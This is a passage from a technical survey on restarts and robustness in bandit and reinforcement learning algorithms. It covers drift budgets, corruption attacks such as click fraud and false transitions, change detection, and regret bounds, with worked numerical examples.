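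A limited memory makes learning possible. If each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it, the learner can hold one arm for a batch of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. Arora and colleagues put an ordinary bandit algorithm inside this scheme. The algorithm chooses an arm, receives the average loss at the end of the batch and then chooses again. If its ordinary regret over n decisions is at most R(n), the policy regret is at most

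τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the regret over T/τ decisions, each lasting τ rounds. The second term accounts for the first m losses in each batch, which still reflect earlier choices and can distort the comparison by up to m per batch. The last term covers an incomplete final batch. For Exp3, R(n) grows with √n, and batches of order T^(1/3) rounds give policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two arms, a million rounds, m = 1 and τ = 100, the three terms are about 31,000, 10,000 and 100.

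*Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) shows that this rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, even if the adversary remembers only one action and the learner sees the losses of all arms.

A restart discards the learner's estimates. When the learner instead holds an arm for a batch, it keeps its estimates but updates them less often, and the opponent has time to forget the learner's earlier actions.

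Holding an arm also weakens the defence against false feedback. An attacker who sees past picks knows the current arm in every round of a batch except the first. If an arm gets its 100 rounds out of 10,000 as a single block, an action-blind attacker can falsify 99 of them with 99 units, almost as efficiently as an attacker who sees every pick. Picking at random in each round prevents this, but an opponent with memory then reacts to a constantly changing mixture of arms, so the rewards the learner sees may be a poor guide to what any one arm would yield if the learner kept playing it.

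## Restarts when the environment itself changes

Half of the people who see an ad for sun cream may click on it in July, and hardly any in December. A site that relies on July's data in December will misjudge the ad even if nobody has falsified the data, because the click rate has changed. A restart discards outdated data as well as falsified data, and much of the theory of restarts comes from research on environments that drift in this way.

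If the best arm changes over time, a comparison with one fixed arm is too lenient. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner's expected reward in each round with that of the arm that is best in that round. No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the arms' means may change without limit. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore limit the total change by a variation budget V:

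Σₜ maxᵢ |μᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − μᵢ,ₜ| ≤ V

Here μᵢ,ₜ is the mean reward of arm i in round t, and the sum runs over rounds 1 to T − 1. At each step, only the largest change among the arms counts. If one ad's click rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, this uses 0.3 units of the variation budget, whether the fall takes one night or a year.

### Restarting Exp3 on a fixed schedule

Rexp3, an algorithm by Besbes and colleagues, runs Exp3 and restarts it every W rounds. Exp3 gives each arm a weight, which starts at 1. It usually picks an arm with probability proportional to its weight, but occasionally picks one uniformly at random. After each pick, it divides the reward by the probability of that pick and multiplies the arm's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the result. Each restart sets all weights back to 1.

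The regret in an epoch has two parts. The first is Exp3's regret against the arm with the highest total reward in the epoch, and it is at most about 2.6√(WK log K). The second is the loss from playing that arm throughout, since it need not be the best in every round. Let Vⱼ be the variation within epoch j, so that no arm's mean can move by more than Vⱼ. If another arm were ever ahead by more than 2Vⱼ, it would be ahead throughout the epoch and have the higher total, which is a contradiction. The arm with the highest total is therefore never more than 2Vⱼ behind, and playing it throughout loses at most 2VⱼW.

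With T/W epochs, the total regret is at most about

2.6 (T/W)√(WK log K) + 2VW

The first term is the cost of relearning and falls with √W, while the drift term grows with W. They are of the same order when

W = (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

which gives regret of order (K log K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, W is about 11,000. The 90 epochs lose at most about 29,000 through relearning and 22,000 through drift.

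No learner can do much better. Besbes and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) using an environment that picks a new best arm at random every W rounds. For a fixed number of arms, the best arm is better than the others by only about 1/√W, so W rounds are too few to identify it reliably. The learner loses about √W in each stretch of W rounds and learns nothing that helps in the next. Each change uses about 1/√W of the variation budget V, so the stretches can be as short as (T/V)^(2/3) rounds.

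Besbes and colleagues show that Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 that keeps every arm's weight from becoming negligible, reaches the same rate without restarting.

Both methods need an estimate of V. If the designer assumes that V is constant but it grows as T^(1/4), Rexp3's regret bound is of order T^(11/12), compared with T^(3/4) if the designer had used the correct V. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is about 316,000 instead of 32,000.

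### Why corruption and drift need different budgets

The corruption budget C adds up how far rewards are from their true values in every round, whereas V adds up only the changes from one round to the next. A burst that shifts rewards by 1 for 1,000 rounds has C = 1,000 but V = 2, because the shift and the return each add 1. A lasting shift of 0.1 halfway through a million rounds has V = 0.1, but it would have C = 50,000 if counted as corruption.

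The table compares the regret bounds from the two kinds of guarantee for two arms, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corruption bound is √(KT) + C, and the drift bound is √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

| Change in a million rounds | C | V | Corruption guarantee | Drift guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 in one block of 1,000 rounds | 1,000 | 2 | 2,400 | 17,000 |
| Shift by 1 in 1,000 separate rounds | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 160,000 |
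| Lasting shift of 0.1 at half time | 50,000 | 0.1 | 51,000 | 7,300 |

Corruption of C can create apparent variation of at most 2C. If the true means are constant and the attacker shifts the apparent means by at most cₜ in round t, the apparent means change by at most cₜ + cₜ₊₁ between rounds t and t + 1. Each round's corruption affects at most two of these changes, so they sum to at most 2C. An attacker who corrupts only non-consecutive rounds can reach this limit, as in the second row.

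A learner could therefore treat an attack as drift with V = 2C, but its guarantee would usually be much weaker because it would not use the fact that the true rewards never moved. When the true rewards are fixed and there is a unique best arm, *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) proves regret under corruption of at most R plus order √(CR), where R is the bound without corruption. If R is 138 and C is 1,000, this is about 510, ignoring constants. The bound can fall below C, so it must measure regret on the falsified rewards. Converting it to regret on the true rewards adds at most 2,000 in this example.

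A drift defence is also designed to follow the new rewards, whereas a corruption defence is designed to ignore them. Following them is a mistake if they are false, and so is ignoring them if the change is real. Suppose ad A's recorded click rate drops for a week. The record looks the same whether visitors have lost interest or a bot is suppressing clicks, so the learner cannot tell from these data alone whether to switch ads.

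### Restarting on evidence of change

A fixed schedule discards good data whenever nothing has changed. For the lasting shift of 0.1, Rexp3's best epoch length is about 52,000 rounds, so it restarts 19 times because of a single change. A learner could instead restart only when it detects a change. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017) do this with UCB in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. One of their detectors, CUSUM, adds up deviations from an earlier average and resets UCB's scores when the sum becomes too large.

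Such detectors easily identify when the arm in use has become worse. Improvements in a neglected arm are harder to detect because the learner hardly ever plays it. Many detection methods also have guarantees only when changes are large enough, or far enough apart, to detect.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, removed these requirements with an algorithm called AdSwitch. It plays the good arms in turn, drops those that look inferior, and occasionally samples dropped arms again. Auer and colleagues use two tests for a change:

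- For a good arm, AdSwitch compares its average over an earlier stretch of n₁ plays with a later average over n₂ plays. It restarts if they differ by more than √(2 log T/n₁) + √(2 log T/n₂).
- For a dropped arm, it compares a new average over n plays with the one recorded when it dropped the arm. It restarts if they differ by more than a quarter of the recorded gap plus √(2 log T/n).

The schedule for sampling dropped arms balances the loss from checking them against the loss from detecting changes late. Ignoring logarithms, a check for changes of size d takes about 1/d² plays, each losing about d. In each round, the learner starts such a check of each dropped arm with probability d√(ℓ/(KT)), where ℓ is the number of the current epoch. Over T rounds, the checks on all K arms lose about √(ℓKT). If a dropped arm becomes the best by d, the learner waits about √(KT/ℓ)/d rounds for a check and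 loses d in each, so each change adds a loss of about √(KT/ℓ). Over ℓ changes, this also totals about √(ℓKT).

With L changes, AdSwitch has expected regret at most of order √(K(L+1)T log T), and it need not know L. The proof relies on AdSwitch almost never restarting without a real change. If nothing changes, all averages stay within their margins with probability at least 1 − 2K/T², but this is no longer guaranteed when rewards are falsified.

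### MASTER and significant shifts

In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) developed MASTER, which adds change detection to many existing algorithms, including UCB. The underlying algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward, such as UCB's highest score. MASTER works in blocks that double in length, starting from one round. In each block, it schedules one new copy of the algorithm to span the whole block and shorter copies to start at random times within it. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, about four copies last 64 rounds each. The shortest copy scheduled for a round chooses the arm and learns from the reward, while the others pause.

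MASTER restarts from a block of one round if either of two tests fails:

1. When a copy ends, MASTER compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. If the reward is much higher, some arm must have improved.
2. After every round, MASTER compares the average optimistic estimate in the block with the average reward. If the estimates are much higher, the rewards have probably fallen.

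MASTER guarantees regret of about the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stretches between changes. It does not need L or V as input. These rates omit constants, logarithms and the number of arms. Neither can be improved, even by a learner given L and V.

The thresholds in the proof are too high for short runs. MASTER multiplies the algorithm's average regret, which is at least 1/√t after t rounds, by 6(log₂ T + 1) log(T/δ). The failure probability δ must be an inverse power of T, a condition repeated in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024). With δ = 1/T and a million rounds, the factor is about 3,500. The second test then requires a difference of more than 10 and the first requires more than 30, but rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1. Neither test could trigger a restart, so MASTER would restart only at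 the scheduled block boundaries.

Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, argue that most changes don't call for a restart. With K arms, they consider an arm unsafe once it has lost at least √(Kn) relative to the best arm in each round over some interval of about n rounds. A significant shift occurs only when every arm has become unsafe since the last significant shift. With two arms, an arm that falls behind by 0.1 per round becomes unsafe after about 200 rounds. If it recovers after 150 rounds, the learner can ignore the change.

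Their algorithm, META, plays its remaining arms at random and estimates the difference in total reward between each pair. It drops an arm if, over some interval of n rounds, another arm's estimated total reward is higher by more than a threshold of order log T × √(Kn), with a minimum threshold for short intervals. It occasionally brings dropped arms back for trials of different lengths, and it restarts only when it has dropped every arm.

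With K arms, T rounds and L̃ significant shifts, META's regret is about √((L̃+1)KT), and it also satisfies the V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate. The bound in the main theorem has an extra factor of log³ T. For a million rounds, this factor is about 2,600, which makes the bound larger than T. A different threshold lowers the factor to about 38 for two arms.

Detectors and restarts are unnecessary if rewards can only fall. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) shows this with RAW-UCB. For each arm, RAW-UCB calculates a UCB score from the arm's last play, its last two plays, its last three and so on, and uses the lowest. When rewards only fall, including older plays can only bias an average upwards, so every score is a valid upper limit. RAW-UCB reaches the V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate without knowing V or T.

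This reliance on recent data also means that a late attack needs few false results. With the margin from Seznec and colleagues' theorem and rewards between 0 and 1, about 310 consecutive showings of ad A without a recorded click are enough at any time to bring its RAW-UCB score down to 0.3, ad B's true click rate. Ordinary UCB was equally easy to mislead at the start of a million-round run, but after 500,000 true results for A, the attacker would need more than 300,000 false ones.

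### What a false alarm costs

An attacker can also make a detector restart the learner when the environment has not changed. The following illustrative example is not from the literature. Ad A has a click rate of 0.5, ad B has a click rate of 0.4, and the learner has settled on A. The detector compares the average of A's last n results with A's long-run average and restarts the learner if they differ by more than h.

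By chance, an average of n results differs from its mean by more than h with probability at most 2exp(−2nh²). The learner needs this probability to be at most 1/T², because it runs the test up to T times. For a million rounds, n must be about 14.2/h². The attacker has to shift n results by h on average, which takes nh, or about 14.2/h, units of corruption. The learner loses 100 relearning after each restart, as in the earlier example.

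| Shift h that triggers a restart | Results compared | Corruption per false alarm | False alarms with C = 500 | Loss from relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 89 | 35 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 354 | 71 | 7 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 1,416 | 142 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 5,664 | 283 | 1 | 100 |

More sensitive tests take more corruption to trigger because they average more results. But a learner that doesn't know how large a change to expect has to test for several sizes, and the attacker can target the test that needs the least corruption. The attacker can use even less by waiting until chance has moved the average partway to that test's threshold.

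The learner loses at most about 3 per unit of corruption here from false alarms alone. It can lose far more if the attacker also misleads it after the restart. An elimination algorithm that has already dropped B is safe from later false data as long as it never restarts. If a detector restarts it at round 500,000, the attacker can use another 50 units to make it drop A. The whole attack takes 85 units with the test that is easiest to trigger, and the learner loses up to 50,000. No second alarm follows, because the attacker lowers only A's results.

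Regular checks on dropped arms, as in AdSwitch, would eventually show that A is better. But these checks are rare, so an attacker needs little corruption to hide a real improvement. Suppose B's click rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the learner is playing A. With AdSwitch's formulas, two arms and a million rounds, a check for changes of size 0.25 starts about once every 21,000 rounds and plays B about 440 times. The learner alternates between the arms during the check, so even an action-blind attacker can predict nearly all of these plays. Hiding the improvement takes at most about 180 units of corruption, and the learner loses about 6,300 clicks before the next such check. Checks for smaller changes are longer and take more corruption to defeat, but they are also rarer.

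Published work describes both kinds of attack on systems that monitor data streams for change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject false changes into a stable stream to force needless adaptation, or who strike during a real change to misdirect the adaptation or cancel it out. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used detectors miss real changes that follow certain patterns. A bandit learner is more exposed to this than a system that sees all incoming data, because it observes only the arms it chooses.

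### Less noise and less drift

A learner needs fewer samples if rewards vary little around their means, but it still has to check whether neglected arms have improved. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, an October 2026 preprint, calculates both costs. Let Q be a limit on the total variance of the rewards, adding up the largest variance among the arms in each round. Restarting an existing low-noise algorithm every W rounds gives expected regret of at most about

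√(KQT/W) + KT/W + VW

up to logarithms, when W is no longer than T. The first term is the cost of noise. The second is the cost of trying every arm again in each epoch, which remains even if rewards have no noise at all. With the best W, the regret is about

K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KVT)

For two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, the sum is about 10,000, ignoring constants, when the noise is at its maximum (Q = 250,000). If Q is 100, the sum falls to about 2,000, of which 1,400 comes from checking for improvements.

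If V is below 1, the learner can reduce the last term from √(KVT) to V√(KT). When rewards have no noise, it first plays every arm once and permanently drops any that start more than 2V below the best. Each mean can move by at most V during the whole run, so a dropped arm can never overtake the arm that started best. The remaining arms are always within 4V of the best, so each check loses at most 4V instead of up to 1. With V = 0.01, the term falls from about 140 to 14.

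When rewards are noisy, the learner first plays the arms until it can identify which ones might still become the best and a narrow range that will contain their means. It then cuts off rewards outside a slightly wider range, which reduces the regret each restart adds. For a fixed number of arms, Q = 1 and V = T^(−1/4), this lowers the regret bound from about T^(3/8) to T^(1/4), or from 178 to 32 for a million rounds. Zhang proves that the improved rate is within one logarithmic factor of the best possible for every Q and V.

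Dropping arms for good is safe only if the limit on V is correct and the reported rewards are accurate. Suppose two noiseless arms give rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and V is 0.01. Because the learner relies on a single observation, an attacker can make it drop the better arm permanently by reporting that arm's first reward as 0.4, which uses only 0.2 units of corruption. The learner then loses about 100,000 in reward over a million rounds.

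### The price of not knowing the drift

Zhang also examines what a learner loses if it doesn't know V. In the simplest case, arm A always gives 1/2 and arm B gives 1/2 − g, but B may rise to 1/2 + g at an unknown time. The rewards have no noise, so pulling B once after the change is enough to detect it.

Suppose the learner tries B with probability p in each round. If nothing changes, it loses r = gpT. If B improves, it waits about 1/p rounds to find out and loses g in each on top of the cost of checking. This extra loss is g/p, which equals g²T/r. A learner that loses less when nothing changes therefore loses more after a change. Zhang proves that no learner can escape this trade-off and that the lowest possible regret after a change is of order

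min{gT, g√T + g²T/(r + g)}

The table shows this value for g = 0.25 and a million rounds, without constants.

| Regret r if nothing changes | Regret if B improves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 6,300 |
| 100 | 870 |
| 250 | 500 |

The same trade-off holds if B's improvement is only temporary. It resembles the one under an action-aware attack, where a small amount of corruption can mislead a learner that explores little. MASTER and META avoid the large losses, but their regret is about √T even when nothing changes.

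Zhang deduces that a learner not given a limit on V must sometimes do worse than the best rate for known V by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4). For two arms and a million rounds, this is about 27, but the constant in the proof is 1/128, so the proven factor is below 1 and the theorem does not establish any loss at that length. Whether a learner can make full use of low noise without knowing Q or V remains open.

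All these guarantees assume that the environment doesn't react to the learner. Wei and Luo, Suk and Kpotufe, and Zhang all assume that the reward distributions are fixed before the first round. Suk and Kpotufe cite a 2021 proof by Marinov and Zimmert that no learner can match the best rate for an unknown number of best-arm switches if an adaptive adversary decides when they happen. In the AdSwitch example, such an adversary could raise B's true reward between checks and lower it again as soon as a check begins. Each cycle would use 0.8 of the variation budget, and the learner would almost never observe the higher reward.

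### Drift and false feedback together

A real platform may face both changing tastes and click fraud. Wei and Luo come close to treating both together when they compare MASTER with an earlier defence for reinforcement learning. If an attacker corrupts L′ episodes, the environment appears to change at most 2L′ times, so MASTER's regret is of order √(L′T). For problems with very small gaps, this is better than the earlier defence's guarantee of L′√T. But MASTER's theorem covers only environments chosen in advance, so as stated it does not apply to an attacker who adapts. Di and Gu's algorithm allows rewards to change under attack, but its regret is measured against one fixed action, so the learner need not follow the changes.

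Rexp3 can handle both problems if the drift is fixed in advance and the attacker is action-blind. This follows from a short calculation that does not come from the literature. The best arm of each epoch is then also fixed in advance, and Exp3's guarantee on the altered rewards holds against it even if the attacker adapts. In an epoch with corruption Cⱼ, converting to true rewards adds at most 2Cⱼ, and the limit on the loss from drift stays the same. Over all epochs, the regret is at most about

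2.6 (T/W)√(WK log K) + 2VW + 2C

The best epoch length depends on the amount of drift, V, but not on the corruption budget, C. With two arms, a million rounds, V = 1 and C = 500, the attack adds at most 1,000 to a loss limit of about 51,000. If the designer treated the attack as drift and prepared for V = 1,001, the epochs would last only about 110 rounds, and the limit on the relearning loss alone would rise to about 290,000.

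## Restarts in reinforcement learning

A bandit learner's choice affects only the reward of the current round. Reinforcement learning deals with the harder problem in which each choice also affects what happens next. For example, when an online shop guides a visitor through several pages, what it shows on one page affects what the visitor does on the next. The learner goes through many episodes of H steps each, where an episode in this example is one visit to the shop. At each step, the learner observes a state, such as the current page and the contents of the basket, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy specifies an action for every state and step. An action's Q-value is the expected total reward for the rest of the episode if the learner takes that action now and acts optimally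 afterwards. It equals the action's expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, where a state's value is the highest Q-value among its actions. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

An attacker can falsify transitions as well as rewards. Suppose a discount brings 80% of visitors to the checkout, where half of them buy something. With a reward of 1 per purchase, the checkout has a value of 0.5 and the discount has a Q-value of 0.4. Bots that accept the discount and then leave might lower the recorded share to 20% and the estimated Q-value to 0.1. The shop still values the checkout correctly, but it undervalues the discount and every earlier page that leads to it. A false reward misstates one step by at most 1, while a false transition can misstate the reward of all remaining steps.

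### Policies as arms

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, carried BARBAR's epochs over to this setting by treating every policy as an arm. With 16 states, four actions and eight steps, there are 4¹²⁸ policies, or about 10⁷⁷, so the learner cannot try each one. But a single episode also provides evidence about every other policy that would have taken some of the same actions in the same states. Their algorithm, BARBAR-RL, uses this overlap. In epoch m, the learner does the following:

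1. It sorts the policies into groups by estimated gap, so that group j contains those that seem about 2⁻ʲ worse than the best.
2. It plans a number of episodes for each group that grows with 4ʲ, as BARBAR does for arms.
3. Before each episode it draws a group at random, in proportion to these plans, and runs whichever policy that group's estimation routine needs next.
4. At the end it estimates all gaps again from this epoch's data alone, with a floor of 2⁻ᵐ.

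The estimation routine, EstAll, stores each observed reward and next state under the state and action that produced them. It simulates other policies by chaining these records together. From the starting state, it looks up the policy's action, takes an unused record for that state and action, moves to the recorded next state and repeats. If too many simulations of a policy run out of records for some state and action, the learner runs that policy in the real environment. Each such set of runs roughly doubles the supply of the missing records. The learner therefore has to run only on the order of SA policies, times a logarithm, for S states and A actions.

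### Repeating an epoch

With true transitions, EstAll almost always finishes within a known number of episodes. False transitions can prevent this, because the records no longer match where the policies lead. If any group's routine is unfinished at the end of an epoch, the learner discards the epoch's data and repeats the epoch with the same plan. Chen and colleagues show that the learner repeats an epoch of N episodes only if the corruption in it is at least of order √N, so the discarded data were too unreliable to be of much use.

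However, an attacker can exploit the repeats. It first corrupts one epoch without stopping EstAll, so that the plan for the next epoch is wrong. It then falsifies enough transitions to make the learner repeat that epoch several times. Suppose 1,000 units of corruption in an epoch of 10,000 episodes make a policy that is worse by 0.1 per episode look best. The learner then loses 4,000 in reward over the next epoch, which has 40,000 episodes. Ignoring constants, each forced repeat requires another √40,000 = 200 units of corruption and loses the learner 4,000 more. BARBAR would have replaced the wrong plan after one epoch.

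These repeats are why the regret bound contains a square. Let Cᵣ be the total corruption of rewards and Cₚ that of transitions, each adding up the largest change at every step. Against an action-blind attacker, the regret over T episodes is of order

min{√T, 1/Δ} + (1 + Cₚ)(Cₚ + Cᵣ)

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and any other. This leaves out logarithms and factors of S, A and H. If the attacker falsifies only rewards, the second term is just Cᵣ.

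*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms* responded to an earlier defence from *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), which builds on layered elimination, a scheme that needs no restarts. According to Chen and colleagues, the earlier defence has regret of order C√T + C², where C is the number of corrupted episodes, however slight the change in each. The table compares the two bounds for a million episodes, again without the other factors.

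| Attack | C√T + C² | Bound for BARBAR-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards shifted by 1 in 100 episodes | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Rewards shifted by 0.01 in 10,000 episodes | No guarantee | 1,100 |
| Transitions shifted by 1 in 100 episodes | 110,000 | 11,000 |

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the square with a different method. It runs several copies of a learner, each prepared for a different level of corruption and each acting in a random share of the episodes. A copy's total reward divided by its share estimates what it would have earned in all episodes. A copy that allows for enough corruption should not fall far behind another on this estimate, so a large shortfall is evidence that its assumed level is too low. This gives regret of order √T + C without knowledge of C. The random shares protect the copies, and the method has no fixed restart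 schedule.

### Stronger attackers and impractical constants

Drawing a group at random gives no protection against an action-aware attacker, who sees the policy before acting. Chen and colleagues therefore eliminate policies permanently, with margins wide enough to tolerate total corruption of about √(HT), or about 2,800 units for a million episodes of eight steps. The algorithm again repeats an epoch whenever EstAll fails to finish, and its regret is of order √T + (Cₚ + Cᵣ)². Wang and colleagues proved that when the budget is unknown, a bandit learner with regret of about √T on uncorrupted data cannot guarantee an attack term better than C². This limit also applies here because bandits are a special case of reinforcement learning.

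The omitted factors are very large. For 16 states, four actions and eight steps, the factor in front of √T in the action-blind bound is about 370,000. After a million episodes, the first term is 370 million, although the learner cannot lose more than 8 million. This term drops below the largest possible loss only after about two billion episodes. The alternative form with 1/Δ gives a useful bound sooner, but only if the best policy beats every other policy by about 0.05. That is unlikely among 10⁷⁷ policies, many of which differ only in states they rarely reach.

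EstAll also requires too much computation to run in this example. The amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, which is only about 177 here. But the routine goes through the policies one by one, and no computer can simulate 10⁷⁷ of them. Chen and colleagues leave an efficient version as an open problem.

### Corrupted human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare episodes and the learner infers the rewards from their choices. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who falsifies these comparisons. After each episode, a person states whether it was better than a fixed reference episode. The attacker sees the true answer and may reverse it, up to C times in total. The attacker does not corrupt the transitions between states.

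Ni and Lai's learner tries to do well in its worst episodes. It maximises the average reward over the worst share α of them, a measure called conditional value at risk. Over n episodes, with d known features that determine the reward, the leading terms of its regret are of order

(d/κ)√(n/α) + dC/(κα)

where κ is a lower limit on how strongly the answers respond to differences in reward. If the learner cares about the worst 5% of episodes, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as for ordinary average reward, but the attack term is 20 times as large. An error in the inferred rewards can fall entirely on the worst episodes, and each of those counts up to 1/α times as much.

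The algorithm keeps every comparison and never restarts. It gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly known features, because a false answer would have the most influence there, and it sets the weight before receiving the answer. Like Di and Gu's bandit algorithm, it needs an upper bound on C as an input. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weights reduced regret compared with an unweighted version.

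### RestartQ-UCB

Restarts play a larger part when the environment itself drifts. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, developed an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB that learns Q-values directly, without estimating transition probabilities. The variation budget V adds up changes between consecutive episodes. For each step, it counts the largest change in any expected reward and the largest total change in the transition probabilities of any state and action. The algorithm divides the run into D epochs of equal length and works as follows:

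1. At the start of each epoch, it sets every Q-value for step h to H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay. It also erases all visit counts and averages.
2. In each state, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
3. It groups the visits to each combination of state, action and step into stages. The first stage has H visits, and each later one is longer by a factor of about 1 + 1/H.
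4. When a stage ends, it adds up the average reward, the average value of the next state and a margin for chance error, using that stage alone. If the result is below the old Q-value, it becomes the new one.

This is a full restart. The learner begins each epoch by overestimating every Q-value, and within the epoch it can only lower those values as evidence comes in.

The number of epochs balances relearning against drift, as in Rexp3. Let T now count steps instead of episodes. Learning from scratch for n steps loses about H²√(SAn), so D epochs of T/D steps lose about H²√(SATD). Within an epoch, the optimal Q-values can change by at most the epoch's variation, with changes in transitions counted H times. Errors of this size can add up over the H steps of an episode, which makes the total loss from drift about HVT/D. The two losses are equal when

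D = (SA)^(−1/3) × V^(2/3) × H^(−2/3) × T^(1/3)

With S = 16, A = 4, V = 8, H = 8 and T = 8,000,000, the run has a million episodes. The formula gives D = ¼ × 4 × ¼ × 200 = 50 epochs of 20,000 episodes each.

After each restart, the learner has 160,000 steps to correct 512 Q-values, or about 310 visits per value on average. The last complete stage would have 33 visits. With a failure probability of 0.01, the margin would still be about 3.6, nearly half the maximum total reward of 8 per episode. An average Q-value would therefore still be much too high when the epoch ends.

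Mao and colleagues also give a version with narrower margins that account for the observed variance. The table shows the regret bounds for both versions and the lower bound for any algorithm, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The learner cannot lose more than 8 million in this example.

| Result | Order of regret | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple margins | (SAV)^(1/3) × H^(5/3) × T^(2/3) | 10,240,000 |
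| Variance-based margins | (SAV)^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3) | 2,560,000 |
| Lower bound | (SAV)^(1/3) × H^(2/3) × T^(2/3) | 1,280,000 |

The proof of the lower bound resembles the one by Besbes and colleagues for bandits, except that the transitions change abruptly while the rewards stay fixed. The best upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 2 here.

Under the variance-based bound, D does not include the factor H^(−2/3), which gives 200 epochs of 5,000 episodes. The bound also holds only for long runs. The algorithm fixes a reference value for a state after on the order of SAH⁶ visits to it, or about 17 million in the example. The whole run has fewer than half that many steps, so the algorithm would never fix a reference value.

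In simulations, Mao and colleagues used a variant of the bidirectional diabolical combination lock, a test in which the learner has to find a sequence of correct actions to earn a large final reward. When the environment changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much as the same algorithm without restarts and 2.52 times as much as a restarted learner that explores by occasionally acting at random. A competing algorithm with restarts and upper confidence bounds did about as well but took over 500 times as long to run. Mao and colleagues note that a more compact description of the environment could shorten this time considerably.

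### Choosing the restart rate without knowing the drift

Double-Restart Q-UCB, also by Mao and colleagues, does not need V. It divides the run into phases of √(HT) episodes, or 125 phases of 8,000 episodes in the example. Before each phase, a bandit algorithm picks one of ten candidate restart rates. RestartQ-UCB then runs at that rate for the phase, and the bandit algorithm receives the total reward as feedback on its choice. Double-Restart Q-UCB uses Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, as the bandit algorithm because the best rate may change in any way from phase to phase.

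The search adds a term of order H^(3/4) × T^(3/4) to the regret, or about 716,000 here. The learner also restarts at least once per phase, so it relearns 125 times even if the environment never changes. Wei and Luo's MASTER avoids the T^(3/4) term by detecting changes, but its bound grows faster with H, and it must store many copies of the learner.

Restart schedules also work for risk-sensitive learners. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restart the learner every W episodes and estimate rewards and transitions only from data since the last restart. They chose restarts over sliding windows and fading weights mainly because restarts are simple and save memory. If V is known, the designer can handle drift and risk separately. The regret bound grows exponentially with the product of H and the strength of the risk preference, and their lower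 bound shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable.

Another learner can also cause the drift. Mao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward, where RestartQ-UCB controls the first agent and cannot observe the second's actions. To the first agent, every change in its partner's policy is a change in the environment. If the partner changes its action for a given state and step at most about T^β times in total, the first agent's shortfall is of order T^((β+2)/3). With β = ½, this is T^(5/6), so the average shortfall per step still tends to zero. The result depends on the partner changing slowly, and an opponent who responds to every episode could change its policy too often for the guarantee to hold.

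### What full restarts waste

A full restart resets every Q-value to its maximum, even if only one reward has changed. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) identify two kinds of waste in RestartQ-UCB: it discards everything it has learned, and it restarts on schedule whether or not its policy still works. They propose three alternatives.

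A partial restart keeps the learned Q-values and raises each by the largest possible change in its optimal value. This increase is Vᵣ + ½VₚQ, where Vᵣ and Vₚ are the variation budgets for rewards and transitions and Q is the largest optimal Q-value at later steps. In Nonaka and colleagues' version of the combination lock, the first action leads to one of two locks. A learner that takes the correct action at every step receives a final reward of 1 from one lock and 0.25 from the other. Every so often the two rewards swap. A single swap changes each reward by 0.75, so a partial restart raises the Q-values by 0.75. In five-step episodes, a full restart raises the Q-values for the first step to 5, and the learner then has to lower all the Q-values again.

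An adaptive restart depends on the rewards the learner has recently received. The learner first measures how many episodes it needs to settle on a policy and uses that number as a window. It then compares three totals: the reward in its first window, r_L, the reward in the latest window, r_C, and the best reward in any window so far, r_B. If n windows remain, it restarts when

n × r_C < r_L + (n − 1) × r_B

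The left side is the reward the agent expects if it carries on. The right side is the reward it would get if it spent one window relearning and then earned its best past reward in all the others.

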